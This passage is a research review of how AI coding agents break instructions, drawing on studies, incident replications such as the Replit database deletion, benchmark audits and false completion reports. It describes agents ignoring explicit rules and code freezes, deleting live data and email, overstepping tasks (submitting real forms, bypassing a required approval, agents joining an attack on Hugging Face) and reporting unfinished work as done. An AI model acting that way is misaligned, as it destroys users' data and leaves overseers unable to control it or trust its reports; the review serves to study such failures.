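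Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, measured separately whether agents find a project's rules and whether they follow them. They took 823 rules from the contributor guides of 12 open-source projects and gave four models 500 bug-fixing tasks. In one condition, they told the agents in the prompt where the guides were and asked them to read the guides first. The agents tried to open the guides in only 28.9% of runs, got any of the text in 12.6%, and broke 43.1% of the rules that applied.

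In the other condition, all the rules were in one local file, which the agents opened in 91.6% of runs. They still broke 34% of the rules. Making the rules easy to find removed only about a fifth of the violations, and the agents committed most of the rest after opening the file. The best combination of model and harness complied with 71.2% of the rules. Agents complied least with rules on AI-assisted contributions, such as a duty to disclose the use of AI, following 27% to 31% of them even with the file.

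The third study, *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), put the constraints in the request itself. It used 358 programming tasks with about eight constraints each, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it or leaving a public interface unchanged. A model generated the constraints from types found in real developers' requests, and five engineers judged 94% of a sample feasible. The best of 19 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, met 70.1% of the constraints and met every item on the checklist in 19.0% of tasks.

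The second figure is low partly because the checklists are long. They average 9.6 items, including items on the order or priority of constraints, and this agent passed 69.0% of all items. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed every item in only about 3% of tasks, so they must have been concentrated in some tasks. On the same assumption, even an agent that passed 95% of items would pass every item in only about 61% of tasks. Requiring every item to pass is also harsh because an agent fails if it sacrifices a minor constraint to a more important one, even when the request told it to.

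Zhu and colleagues found that, across the models they compared, agents followed limits on which parts of the code to change more often (66.6% of cases) than instructions on how to work (50.1%) or what to report (41.0%). Agents followed a required order of steps in only 46.7% of cases. The model that judged the results was less reliable on order than on simpler rules, so some of these apparent failures may be the judge's mistakes.

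Agents broke instructions much less often in other tests. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which agents complied with individual policies 79.75% to 85.64% of the time. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of actions that overstep an agent's boundaries, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved at average rates of 3.80% and 8.50% in two families of tasks. Those averages cover 11 kinds of misbehaviour, with individual rates from zero to 30%. The rate at which agents break instructions depends heavily on which instructions researchers choose.

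Most of these violation rates are far higher than the two to four complaints about constraints per 100 messages in real sessions. Many messages contain no constraint to violate, and developers probably overlook or tolerate many violations. Dang and colleagues found that, in runs that fixed the bug, half of the violations occurred while the agent was working. For example, an agent might not run the tests before saving a change. Someone who read only the finished code would not see these violations.

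### Why agents break clear instructions

Zhu and colleagues had a model suggest reasons for 20,726 failures. The agent seemed not to have noticed the constraint in 38.2% of them, to have prioritized something else in 21.9%, and to have been unable to comply in only 5.2%. These reasons are hypotheses, because the model inferred them from the constraints and the judge's comments, but other experiments show several ways such failures happen.

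One reason agents break instructions is that the instruction disappears during a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session nears the limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, when the user said something like "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary had kept the constraint in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in only 2 of those, compared with 28 of the other 75.

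Even when the user repeated the constraint after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions, so forgetting wasn't the only cause. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and stronger models may do better.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied the summaries produced by compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 19% of the users' constraints. They left out 6.2% of the statements about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it was building by reading its own files, but an instruction not to touch a certain folder may exist only in the conversation.

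Models also differ in how many rules they keep in their summaries. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. These omissions can't explain why agents began to cheat in that test, because the cheating started before the first summary.

Tang and colleagues attribute only 4.30% of their episodes to lost context. That may be too low, since a chat log doesn't necessarily show what a summary left out, and lost context could have caused some of the failures that have no specific explanation.

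Default habits can also override a stated preference. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a developer asked for minimal code, and the agent added checks for unusual cases in data that the program had already validated. Consistent examples in existing code can override a default even though a written instruction sometimes fails to. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), agents could implement the same thing in two ways, and with no existing code to imitate, they chose the same way in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code used the other way, they followed the code in 359 of 360 runs.

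A third problem is conflict between an agent's instructions and the code it works on. For example, a project's context file may describe a convention that the team has since abandoned. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, cite an experiment of this kind with Claude Code and Codex, in which 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains that developers train models to rank instructions above anything they read through a tool, so that a malicious web page can't redirect them. Agents treat the context file as an instruction but read the code through a tool, so they follow the file. The proposed remedy is to add a sentence saying that existing code takes precedence.

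To the team, the agent seems to be ignoring how the project does things. By the counterfactual test, this is a specification error, because the agent did what the file said and a reviewer could have found the error by comparing the file with the code. But when the request itself says which of two conflicting constraints is more important, an agent that fails to uphold that one has made an execution error. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, agents upheld the more important constraint in only 64.0% of such cases.

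Finally, agents can neglect the rules for a task in trying to finish it. Zhu and colleagues found that in many of the failures over priority, agents chose the most direct fix and neglected the requirement that the request had ranked higher. Abdo and Brom saw something similar in their own work with Claude Code, where their instructions required the coordinating agent to stop whenever a check found a change to a file that no task had declared. The agent recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those 11. Continuing may often have been sensible, since most of the changes came from the researchers' own requests or from the software environment, but the rule made no exception for them.

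Abdo and Brom also describe another team's experiment with agents that worked in repeated rounds. When only the prompt stated the maximum number of rounds, agents exceeded it, in one case reaching 67 rounds against a limit of 30. The team's alternative was to have the controlling program count the rounds and end the loop, so the limit no longer depended on the model following the prompt.

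## What caused the documented incidents

When agents broke instructions in real coding sessions, they seldom did lasting damage. Incident reports cover the rarer cases, such as an agent deleting a live database or sending a stranger a large sum of money. Of 72 reported incidents that did real harm, between 29% and 75% count as specification errors, depending mostly on who should have known about a danger in the agent's surroundings. In three well-known cases, however, the user had given a clear instruction that would have prevented the harm if the agent had followed it.

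### Rebuilding an incident without its cause

Journalists and companies often name the cause of an incident but rarely test it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, test such causes with a system called ROGUE-AI, which rebuilds each incident offline in two versions. The *incident condition* contains the hazard, meaning the part of the surroundings that people blamed for the harm. The *matched control* is the same except that the hazard is missing. The effect of a hazard H on a model M is

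τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where h is the harm and "do" means that the experimenters add or remove the hazard themselves. If agents running on a model did harm in 30% of runs with the hazard and 1% without it, τ_M would be 29 percentage points.

One replication is based on a July 2025 incident at Replit, a company whose users build apps by describing them, in which an agent deleted a customer's live database. In the replication, an agent has to repair a broken search during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the code. The project's tests use the live database and recreate one of its tables, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

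Language models did most of the research to find and reconstruct the incidents. They collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and compared each record with the most detailed source they could open. They corrected 76 records, and sources contradicted another two. In one of those two, a headline blamed an agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

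A model from a different company reviewed each replication. Each replication was also tested with a script that behaved recklessly, which had to cause harm in the incident condition and none in the control. After each run, ordinary code checked the files, databases and sent mail for harm, since agents often misreport what they did.

Wang, Alam and colleagues tested five models on 108 replications of 96 incidents, running each model three times in each condition. The agents did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs in the incident condition, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control runs.

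### What the replications establish

The low rates in the controls are strong evidence that these hazards can cause harm. Every replication in the incident condition contains a hazard by design, so the 18% to 33% range doesn't estimate how often agents fail in practice. Attackers are also overrepresented, since they are present in 60 of the 108 replications but were present in only 10 of the 72 incidents that did real harm. The rates were similar without an attacker, at 20% to 31%.

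Wang, Alam and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of the 108 replications. But the five current models reproduced it in only 57 (53%), and older or weaker models in another 23. The other 16 successful replications required changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the original product.

The other 12 never reproduced, mostly because the public reports describe the harmful command but not the conversation that led to it. A failed reproduction doesn't prove a report wrong. Few reports name the model that the agent used, so even a successful reproduction doesn't prove that the hazard caused the original incident.

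Some results also depend on how the replication was built. When another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, the two versions agreed in only 6 cases on whether the harm recurred. Seven replications had no control that differed only in the hazard. Nearly all the runs used one simple program to connect the model to its tools. Wang, Alam and colleagues also tried ten replications in two real products, Codex and Claude Code. Harm occurred in 3 of 30 runs with each product, all in the same replication.

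### Sorting the 72 harmful incidents

Two language models gave each incident a single cause, and a third settled their disagreements. The 72 incidents with real harm had these causes:

| Cause | What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient, amount or unit | 23 |
| Unchecked authority | Did roughly what the user asked, but took a drastic step that people would normally confirm or limit | 21 |
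| Goal overreach | Left the scope of its task, for example by tampering with tests | 10 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule | 7 |
| Other, including attacks | | 11 |

Wang, Alam and colleagues don't divide these causes into specification and execution errors. The shares in the next table are this report's own calculation from their counts, based on the relation between the requirement (R), the specification (S) and the environment assumptions (W).

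| What counts as a specification error | Incidents | Share of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked authority | 21 | 29% |
| Also wrong target | 44 | 61% |
| Also goal overreach | 54 | 75% |

In cases of unchecked authority, the agent met the specification (S) and the result was still wrong, so S lacked a limit or a confirmation step. A wrong target is a specification error if the user held a false belief about the surroundings (W), and an execution error if the agent chose the wrong target on its own. Overreach is a specification error only if the instruction set no boundary and even a perfect executor would have needed one. Breaking an explicit rule is always an execution error.

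The 75% figure is too high. One agent sent cryptocurrency worth about $441,000 because it got the unit wrong, which was the agent's own mistake. If half of the wrong-target incidents began with an agent's false belief about its surroundings, and all the overreach was the agents' fault, the share would be about 45%.

The 29% could be too low or too high. The labellers chose the cause closest to the agent's decision, so they counted deleting the wrong database as a wrong target even if the task was unclear. They used "unchecked authority" only when nothing else fitted. Both rules lower the count of specification errors. On the other hand, some of the 21 could count as execution errors, because a careful agent might have asked before taking a drastic step. The labels are also uncertain. When a model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it chose the same cause for 55.

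The replications give some support to this division. In the ten with a wrong target, all five models did harm at nearly the same rate, 17% to 21%, as one would expect if the surroundings mattered more than the model. In the eight with a disregarded instruction, the two GPT models never did harm, while the other three did in 23% to 30% of runs. Both comparisons rest on few replications.

### Changing one thing before the harmful step

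Wang, Alam and colleagues also examined 208 runs that ended in harm. They stopped each run just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, five times with nothing changed and five times after each of several edits. One edit removed the request for the step, and another added a warning to the latest tool output. They concluded that an edit had revealed a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length didn't.

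| What the edits showed | Runs | Share of 208 |
|---|---|---|
| The task asked for the step | 63 | 30% |
| The agent never saw the hazard | 53 | 25% |
| The agent saw the hazard and acted anyway | 42 | 20% |
| The user needed to repeat a rule | 32 | 15% |
| The step was a rare slip | 14 | 7% |

A run can appear in more than one row, and the table omits some smaller causes. In 63 runs, the task asked for the harmful step. These are the clearest specification errors, because any agent that followed its instructions would have taken the same step. In 94 runs, the task asked for the step, the agent never saw the hazard, or both. Counting all 94 as specification errors puts their share at 45%.

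The test does not fully support the labels. A run is labeled "never saw the hazard" if a warning stopped the harm, but a warning can also help an agent that saw the evidence and didn't understand it. In 64 of 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent had already read a tool output showing the hazard, according to a model's review of the runs. The agent did not name the danger before acting in any of the 164.

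The researchers labeled a run "saw the hazard and acted anyway" if harm continued in at least four of the five unchanged repeats and no edit, including the warning, halved it. For an edit to count, the 95% confidence intervals before and after it also could not overlap, which with five repeats requires a drop from five harmful choices to none. A warning that reduced harmful choices from five to one would not have counted, so the total of 42 runs with this label may be too high. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced 37 of the 42.

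In another experiment, the researchers changed one element and reran whole sessions. For each model, they chose 7 to 11 replications in which that model had usually done harm.

| Change | Runs with harm, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
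| Note stating the hazard | 58–82% |
| Task names the safe method | 17–60% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 3–62% |

Repeating a rule helped little. Telling the agent while it was working that the hazard existed and what would happen worked best. With that note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 runs.

Only someone who knows about a hazard can write such a note, and a person who knew that the tests erase live data would probably just fix the tests. Software can sometimes give the warning instead, for instance if a testing tool prints the name of the database it is about to clear. Naming the safe method also improves the specification, and for most models it helped nearly as much as the note did. A user could habitually ask for a temporary database without knowing that the usual one is dangerous.

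### The Replit database

The Replit customer was SaaStr, an online business community. By its own account, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles after nine days of work on an app. SaaStr had repeatedly declared a code freeze, including eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent apparently got empty results from the database and responded by running destructive commands.

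An agent that obeyed the freeze would not have deleted anything, so this was an execution error. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, saw it that way at the time. The Stack quotes his complaint that the tool "ignores all orders and deletes your database".

But SaaStr also misunderstood the environment, not realizing that the preview and development versions of the app would share one database. It later called the agent's access to live data the biggest issue. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that Replit would separate the databases automatically and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to a development database, and for most apps the agent can read live data only through a copy that it can't change.

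The loss would not have happened if the agent had obeyed its instructions or if it had used a separate database, so both failures were causes. A separate database is the better safeguard because it works even if the agent disobeys. SaaStr doubts that Replit's new features can enforce a freeze.

ROGUE-AI's version differs from the incident in a way that favours the environmental explanation, because running tests doesn't obviously violate a code freeze, whereas running destructive commands on live data does. Even so, the results varied widely between models. The models wiped the records in about half of all runs, but GPT-5.6-luna did so in none of its 66 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in none of 3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 3. The other two models must therefore have caused most of the harm.

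### The DataTalks.Club infrastructure

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the platform behind the DataTalks.Club online courses while using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of those it manages in a *state file*. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes these steps:

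1. To save $5 to $10 a month, he added the new site to the setup that ran the course platform. Claude advised him to keep them separate.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform assumed that nothing existed and began creating duplicates. He noticed a long list of new resources and stopped it.
3. He told the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those.
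4. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform files to the new computer and pointed the agent to them. Without his noticing, the agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform.
5. The agent announced that it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because that would be simpler. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it continue.

The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with its automatic backups. Amazon found a remaining copy and restored it 24 hours later.

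The instruction to delete only the duplicates was correct, but the agent deleted far more, so by the counterfactual test this was an execution error. Fortune (2026), however, traced the root cause to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop." Grigorev blames himself for delegating such commands and for relying on backups he hadn't tested. One could also trace the failure to the decision to share one setup.

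Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that incidents arise from a chain of causes. They group these causes into the system's design, its context (including the task and tools), and the agent's errors of observation, understanding, decision or action. The possible remedies differ by group.

Grigorev considered the agent's proposal and approved it because he believed the command would affect only the new resources. He had caught the earlier mistake from a list of what Terraform was creating, but this time he saw only the agent's explanation. A list of everything the command would delete would have included his database.

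### The deleted email

Wang, Alam and colleagues also describe an assistant running on OpenClaw, an agent program. Its user had told it only to suggest which emails to delete. As in the compaction experiment with emails, OpenClaw dropped the instruction when it summarised the session. The assistant then deleted more than 200 emails.

The instruction was clear, and following it would have prevented the loss. This is an execution error if the agent includes the software around the model, although the model itself may have followed all the text it still had. In the ROGUE-AI version, GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 33 runs.

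### Agents that went beyond their task

Developers discover most cases of overreach by evaluating their own models. Of the 199 incidents that qualified for replication, 27 involved goal overreach, and 21 of those came from vendors' evaluations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases. Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites, including submitting a sensitive form. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

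Someone writing a test might not think to include "do not submit real forms", but a sensible contractor wouldn't need to be told, so it seems fairer to call these execution errors.

More information doesn't always stop an agent. In a separate assessment of cybersecurity tests that had affected real organisations, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and continued. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

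The largest incident of this kind involved tens of thousands of agents in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. Some had impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that nobody had assigned to them, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt only the first step, with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. A line in the configuration mentioned a message board, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests there. When the line mentioned a read-only service instead, none of the 70 posted. In another run, a rule prohibited messages to other workers, and an added sentence described how agents would be scored. Of the 50 agents without a key, 39 still posted.

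Whoever set the task made a specification error by wrongly assuming that every agent had its key. In the run with the rule, the agents also contributed to the failure by breaking an explicit instruction.

### Could a reviewer have known?

The incident and control versions of a replication give the agent the same instruction, so nobody could tell from the instruction alone which version would lead to harm. To find the hazard, a reviewer has to ask about the agent's environment or inspect it.

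Only some people could have identified the Replit hazard in advance. Replit could have told a reviewer that testing and the live site used the same database, but another person at SaaStr might also have believed they were separate. In ROGUE-AI's version, the project's introductory file says that the database is shared, so a reviewer or the agent could have learned this by reading it.

At DataTalks.Club, the agent loaded the old state file after Grigorev had told it what to delete. The email assistant lost its instruction mid-session. In both cases the hazard arose after the instruction, so a reviewer who read the instruction beforehand could at most have foreseen that something like it might happen.

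Sometimes the user and the agent both overlook an existing hazard. Apple's iCloud service can move a file's contents off a computer and leave an empty placeholder. In one incident, an agent reorganising a user's documents copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. In the replication, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same in all three of their runs, and the placeholders passed the user's check.

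A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did no harm in this replication, so what had looked like a specification error now looks like an execution error. Across the 63 replications that Wang, Alam and colleagues could compare, Sonnet 5.5 did harm in 12% of incident runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. As models improve, people may therefore start to blame agents for failures that they once blamed on instructions.

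The people involved responded mainly by changing what their agents could reach. Replit separated its databases, and Anthropic cut off live web access. Grigorev turned on deletion protection, stored backups separately and moved the state file to shared storage. He also now reads every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself. Reading the plans is a form of specification review, but each plan lists specific changes computed from the actual state of the system.

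### How incidents get onto a list

Four other collections sort failures of AI agents or similar systems, each with its own rule for what to include: *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), and *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

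| Collection | Cases | What a case needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Alam and colleagues | 199, of which 72 did real harm | An action that the agent chose caused the harm or served an attacker |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | A public source and a supporting quotation; demonstrations count |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 695 | Harm from a breakdown between a person and a deployed agent |
| Paul and Nandy | 150 | At least two interacting AI components, a documented cause, and an effect on users or an alert to staff |
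| METR | 44 | The agent acted clearly against the user's intention |

Some of these rules largely determine the answer in advance. METR's list covers agents that deliberately act against their user's intention, so it leaves out ordinary specification errors, where an agent faithfully carries out a bad instruction. The list is useful for studying overreach and deception, and 25 of its incidents involve both. But 18 of the 44 incidents come from METR's own evaluations and 21 from Anthropic's published accounts of its models, so which incidents appear depends heavily on who looked for them and who chose to publish.

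Paul and Nandy sort failures by the component where they began, such as document search (25% of incidents) or tool use (19%). None of their five categories covers mistakes in the user's instructions. In one case, an automatic job changed how a system indexed its documents, and the system gave fluent answers from irrelevant sources for nine days until a user complained. Half of the incidents were silent failures like this, which took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

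The rules also affect how important attackers seem. In the registry by Kumar and colleagues, 87 of the 184 records with real harm (47%) are failures without an attacker. The figure for Wang, Alam and colleagues is 86%. The registry goes back to 2022 and includes attacks on AI systems and harm from people acting on an AI's output, which probably explains much of the difference. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating their shares as failure rates. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, removing the ten largest sources raises the share with real harm from 24% to 40%.

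Wang, Zhu and colleagues drew their cases from two public databases. They defined agents broadly enough to include a Microsoft chatbot that declared its love for a journalist. They checked a sample of 280 records that their search had excluded and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the relevant incidents in the databases.

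Accounts of the same incident can also differ. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that Amazon's agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours after bypassing a required second approval. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, according to press coverage cited by Wang, Alam and colleagues.

Every public list also includes only failures that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting, so failures involving unstated preferences are probably much rarer there than in ordinary work.

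Even a well-known incident may lack the evidence needed to classify it. SaaStr, for example, describes its warnings to the agent but doesn't quote them. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases usually omit sensitive information, such as the agent's reasoning. They recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request.

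## Checks that pass when the result is wrong

Incident lists include only the failures that somebody noticed, and people can miss a failure when the tests pass or the agent reports success. Maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed a well-known benchmark's tests, and agents often report work as complete when it isn't.

### Losses between the wish and the report

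Information can be lost at three steps in an agent's task: when the person describes what they want, when the person or the agent turns that description into tests, and when the agent reports the outcome.

- **From wish to specification.** The request "could we paginate?" in Tang and colleagues' study didn't rule out endless scrolling, so a test for endless scrolling would have passed even though the developer wanted separate pages.
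- **From specification to tests.** Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, describe an agent that was building mail software. The official standard in its workspace gave the order of the arguments in the command for moving messages. The agent wrote a test with the order reversed, and then changed its code to match the test.
- **From tests to report.** Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the change that the developer was waiting for never arrived. The tests covered the code but not its delivery.

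The pagination failure is a specification error and the other two are execution errors, so a validation gap can hide either kind. The gap also affects how many of each kind people count. If agents produce 100 wrong results, half from each kind of error, good tests based on the specification might catch 40 of the execution errors but only 5 of the specification errors. Tests that repeat the agent's misreadings might catch only 10 of the execution errors.

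| Wrong results that remain | Specification errors | Execution errors | Specification share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any tests | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After good tests | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| After tests that repeat the agent's misreadings | 45 | 40 | 53% |

The agents and instructions are the same in every row, so a team with good tests could find that most of its remaining failures begin in the specification, while a team with poor tests sees an even split.

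### Audits of coding benchmarks

Engineers have examined the tests in coding benchmarks more closely than most other checks. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report and the project's code, and its fix counts as correct if it passes tests taken from the developers' fix. The agent never sees these tests.

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers for each. According to Zeng and colleagues, the engineers flagged 38.3% of the problems for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept 500 problems and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

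Two years later, the company concluded that this selection was flawed too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had serious faults in the tests or the description.

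In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the agent covered only one.

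These faults make correct results fail, which is the reverse of a validation gap. They still distort the count of errors, because a researcher who saw only the failed test would blame the agent for a mistake in the task. The audit was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, because it covered only problems that a model kept failing.

A model can also pass by remembering the answer, which is not evidence that it can work out requirements people leave unstated. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

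OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review assisted by AI agents found 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1% broken. This time the faults included true validation gaps, where tests let incomplete fixes pass. These gaps were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

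### Patches that pass the tests but would not be merged

Even fair tests can leave out much of what people want, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how much. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

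The reviewers also assessed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

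"Roughly half" is a loose estimate because the 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 80%. Maintainers also have no single fixed standard for what they want, since these reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches their own projects had accepted.

Reviewers rejected patches because the main functionality didn't work, the patch broke other code, or the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 had slightly more acceptable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality.

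The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches. Newer models may also do better. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of those problems. This result differs from OpenAI's audit, which covered problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. METR's sample included patches from weaker models, whose failures were more often real.

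An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), had even worse results. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. METR reviewed 15 of the patches and found none ready to merge, including four that passed all of the developers' tests. One of those four had a fault in its main function, three had poor documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes per patch to repair these four.

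### When the code and the tests share a misreading

A misreading is especially hard to catch when the agent that misread the specification also writes the tests. Suppose a booking system should allow free cancellation until the end of the day before an appointment, and the agent takes this to mean 24 hours before. A customer who cancels a 10 a.m. Tuesday appointment at 8 p.m. on Monday will be wrongly charged. The agent's test will still pass, because it checks that the system charges this customer.

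The chance that a mistake gets through is

P(code wrong and test agrees) = P(code wrong) × P(test agrees | code wrong)

If the agent misreads 10% of the requirements and an independent tester makes the same mistake in 10% of those cases, 1% of the requirements end up wrong and undetected. If the tests are instead based on the agent's own reading, they repeat nearly all of its mistakes, and the figure rises to almost 10%.

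Zeng and colleagues saw this in their benchmark, where agents extend their own code through a series of long steps and hidden tests grade each step. In one run, an agent on Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for laying out web pages. The program passed every test the agent could see but got the size of some elements wrong. Only 2 of the visible tests covered that type of layout, compared with 22 of the hidden ones.

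On the same steps, agents that passed differed from agents that failed mainly in what they checked their work against. In a task about encrypted connections, one successful agent obtained an independent test suite and fixed the bugs it revealed. Another agent failed after testing its program only against one existing implementation.

Zietsman tested a related situation by having models review code that contained planted bugs, without giving them a specification. One bug swapped the required fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed the swap in all five runs and each time described the wrong values as the official ones. The OpenAI model and Amazon's reviewer also missed it every time, while Google's Gemini caught it every time. A reviewer from another company can therefore help, but only if its model has learned the rule.

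The second experiment accidentally showed how much a written statement of intent matters. The code comments originally stated the correct convention, so the reviewing model could compare the code with them. Zietsman replaced them with neutral comments and reran the experiment. This time the model missed that a function calculated interest rates by the wrong method and flagged a different issue instead.

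None of these experiments had one model write both the code and the tests. Zietsman cites a 2025 paper that comes closer. It found that tests written by models mostly covered the kinds of mistakes that models make and neglected the more varied mistakes that human programmers make.

*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether starting from the specification helps. PBT stands for property-based testing, in which a program checks a general rule, such as "no user can read a record they were not granted access to", against many generated inputs. The study used 25 applications that agents had built from written product requirements. One testing agent had to write rules from the requirements before it opened the code, and could add more afterwards. The other saw only the code.

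| | Started from the specification | Saw only the code |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Bugs the other agent missed | 56 | 43 |

Testing from the specification and testing from the code together found 169 different bugs, and testing from the code alone missed a third of them. The bugs found only from the specification were mostly faults in calculations or in how records change over time, while those found only from the code more often involved badly formed or oversized inputs.

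The specification doesn't account for all of this difference, because the two agents also had different prompts. In a more closely matched comparison, one agent set its rules using only the specification and another using only the code. The two agents again found very different bugs, but the specification-only agent found fewer overall. Reading the code evidently helps testers find weak points, even if the code is a poor guide to what the program should do.

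The bug counts depend on judgements by Claude Opus 5, which also wrote the tests, so its judgements may repeat some of the mistakes in the tests. The researchers checked only 25 of the bugs by hand.

### False reports of completion

People often rely on the agent's report when they don't read the code. Several studies have measured how often such reports are wrong, but the studies count different things.

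| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes with a developer's objection in which the agent misreported its work | 22.58% |
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37.24% of 435 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Failed steps that the agent reported as complete, without naming a problem | 52% |
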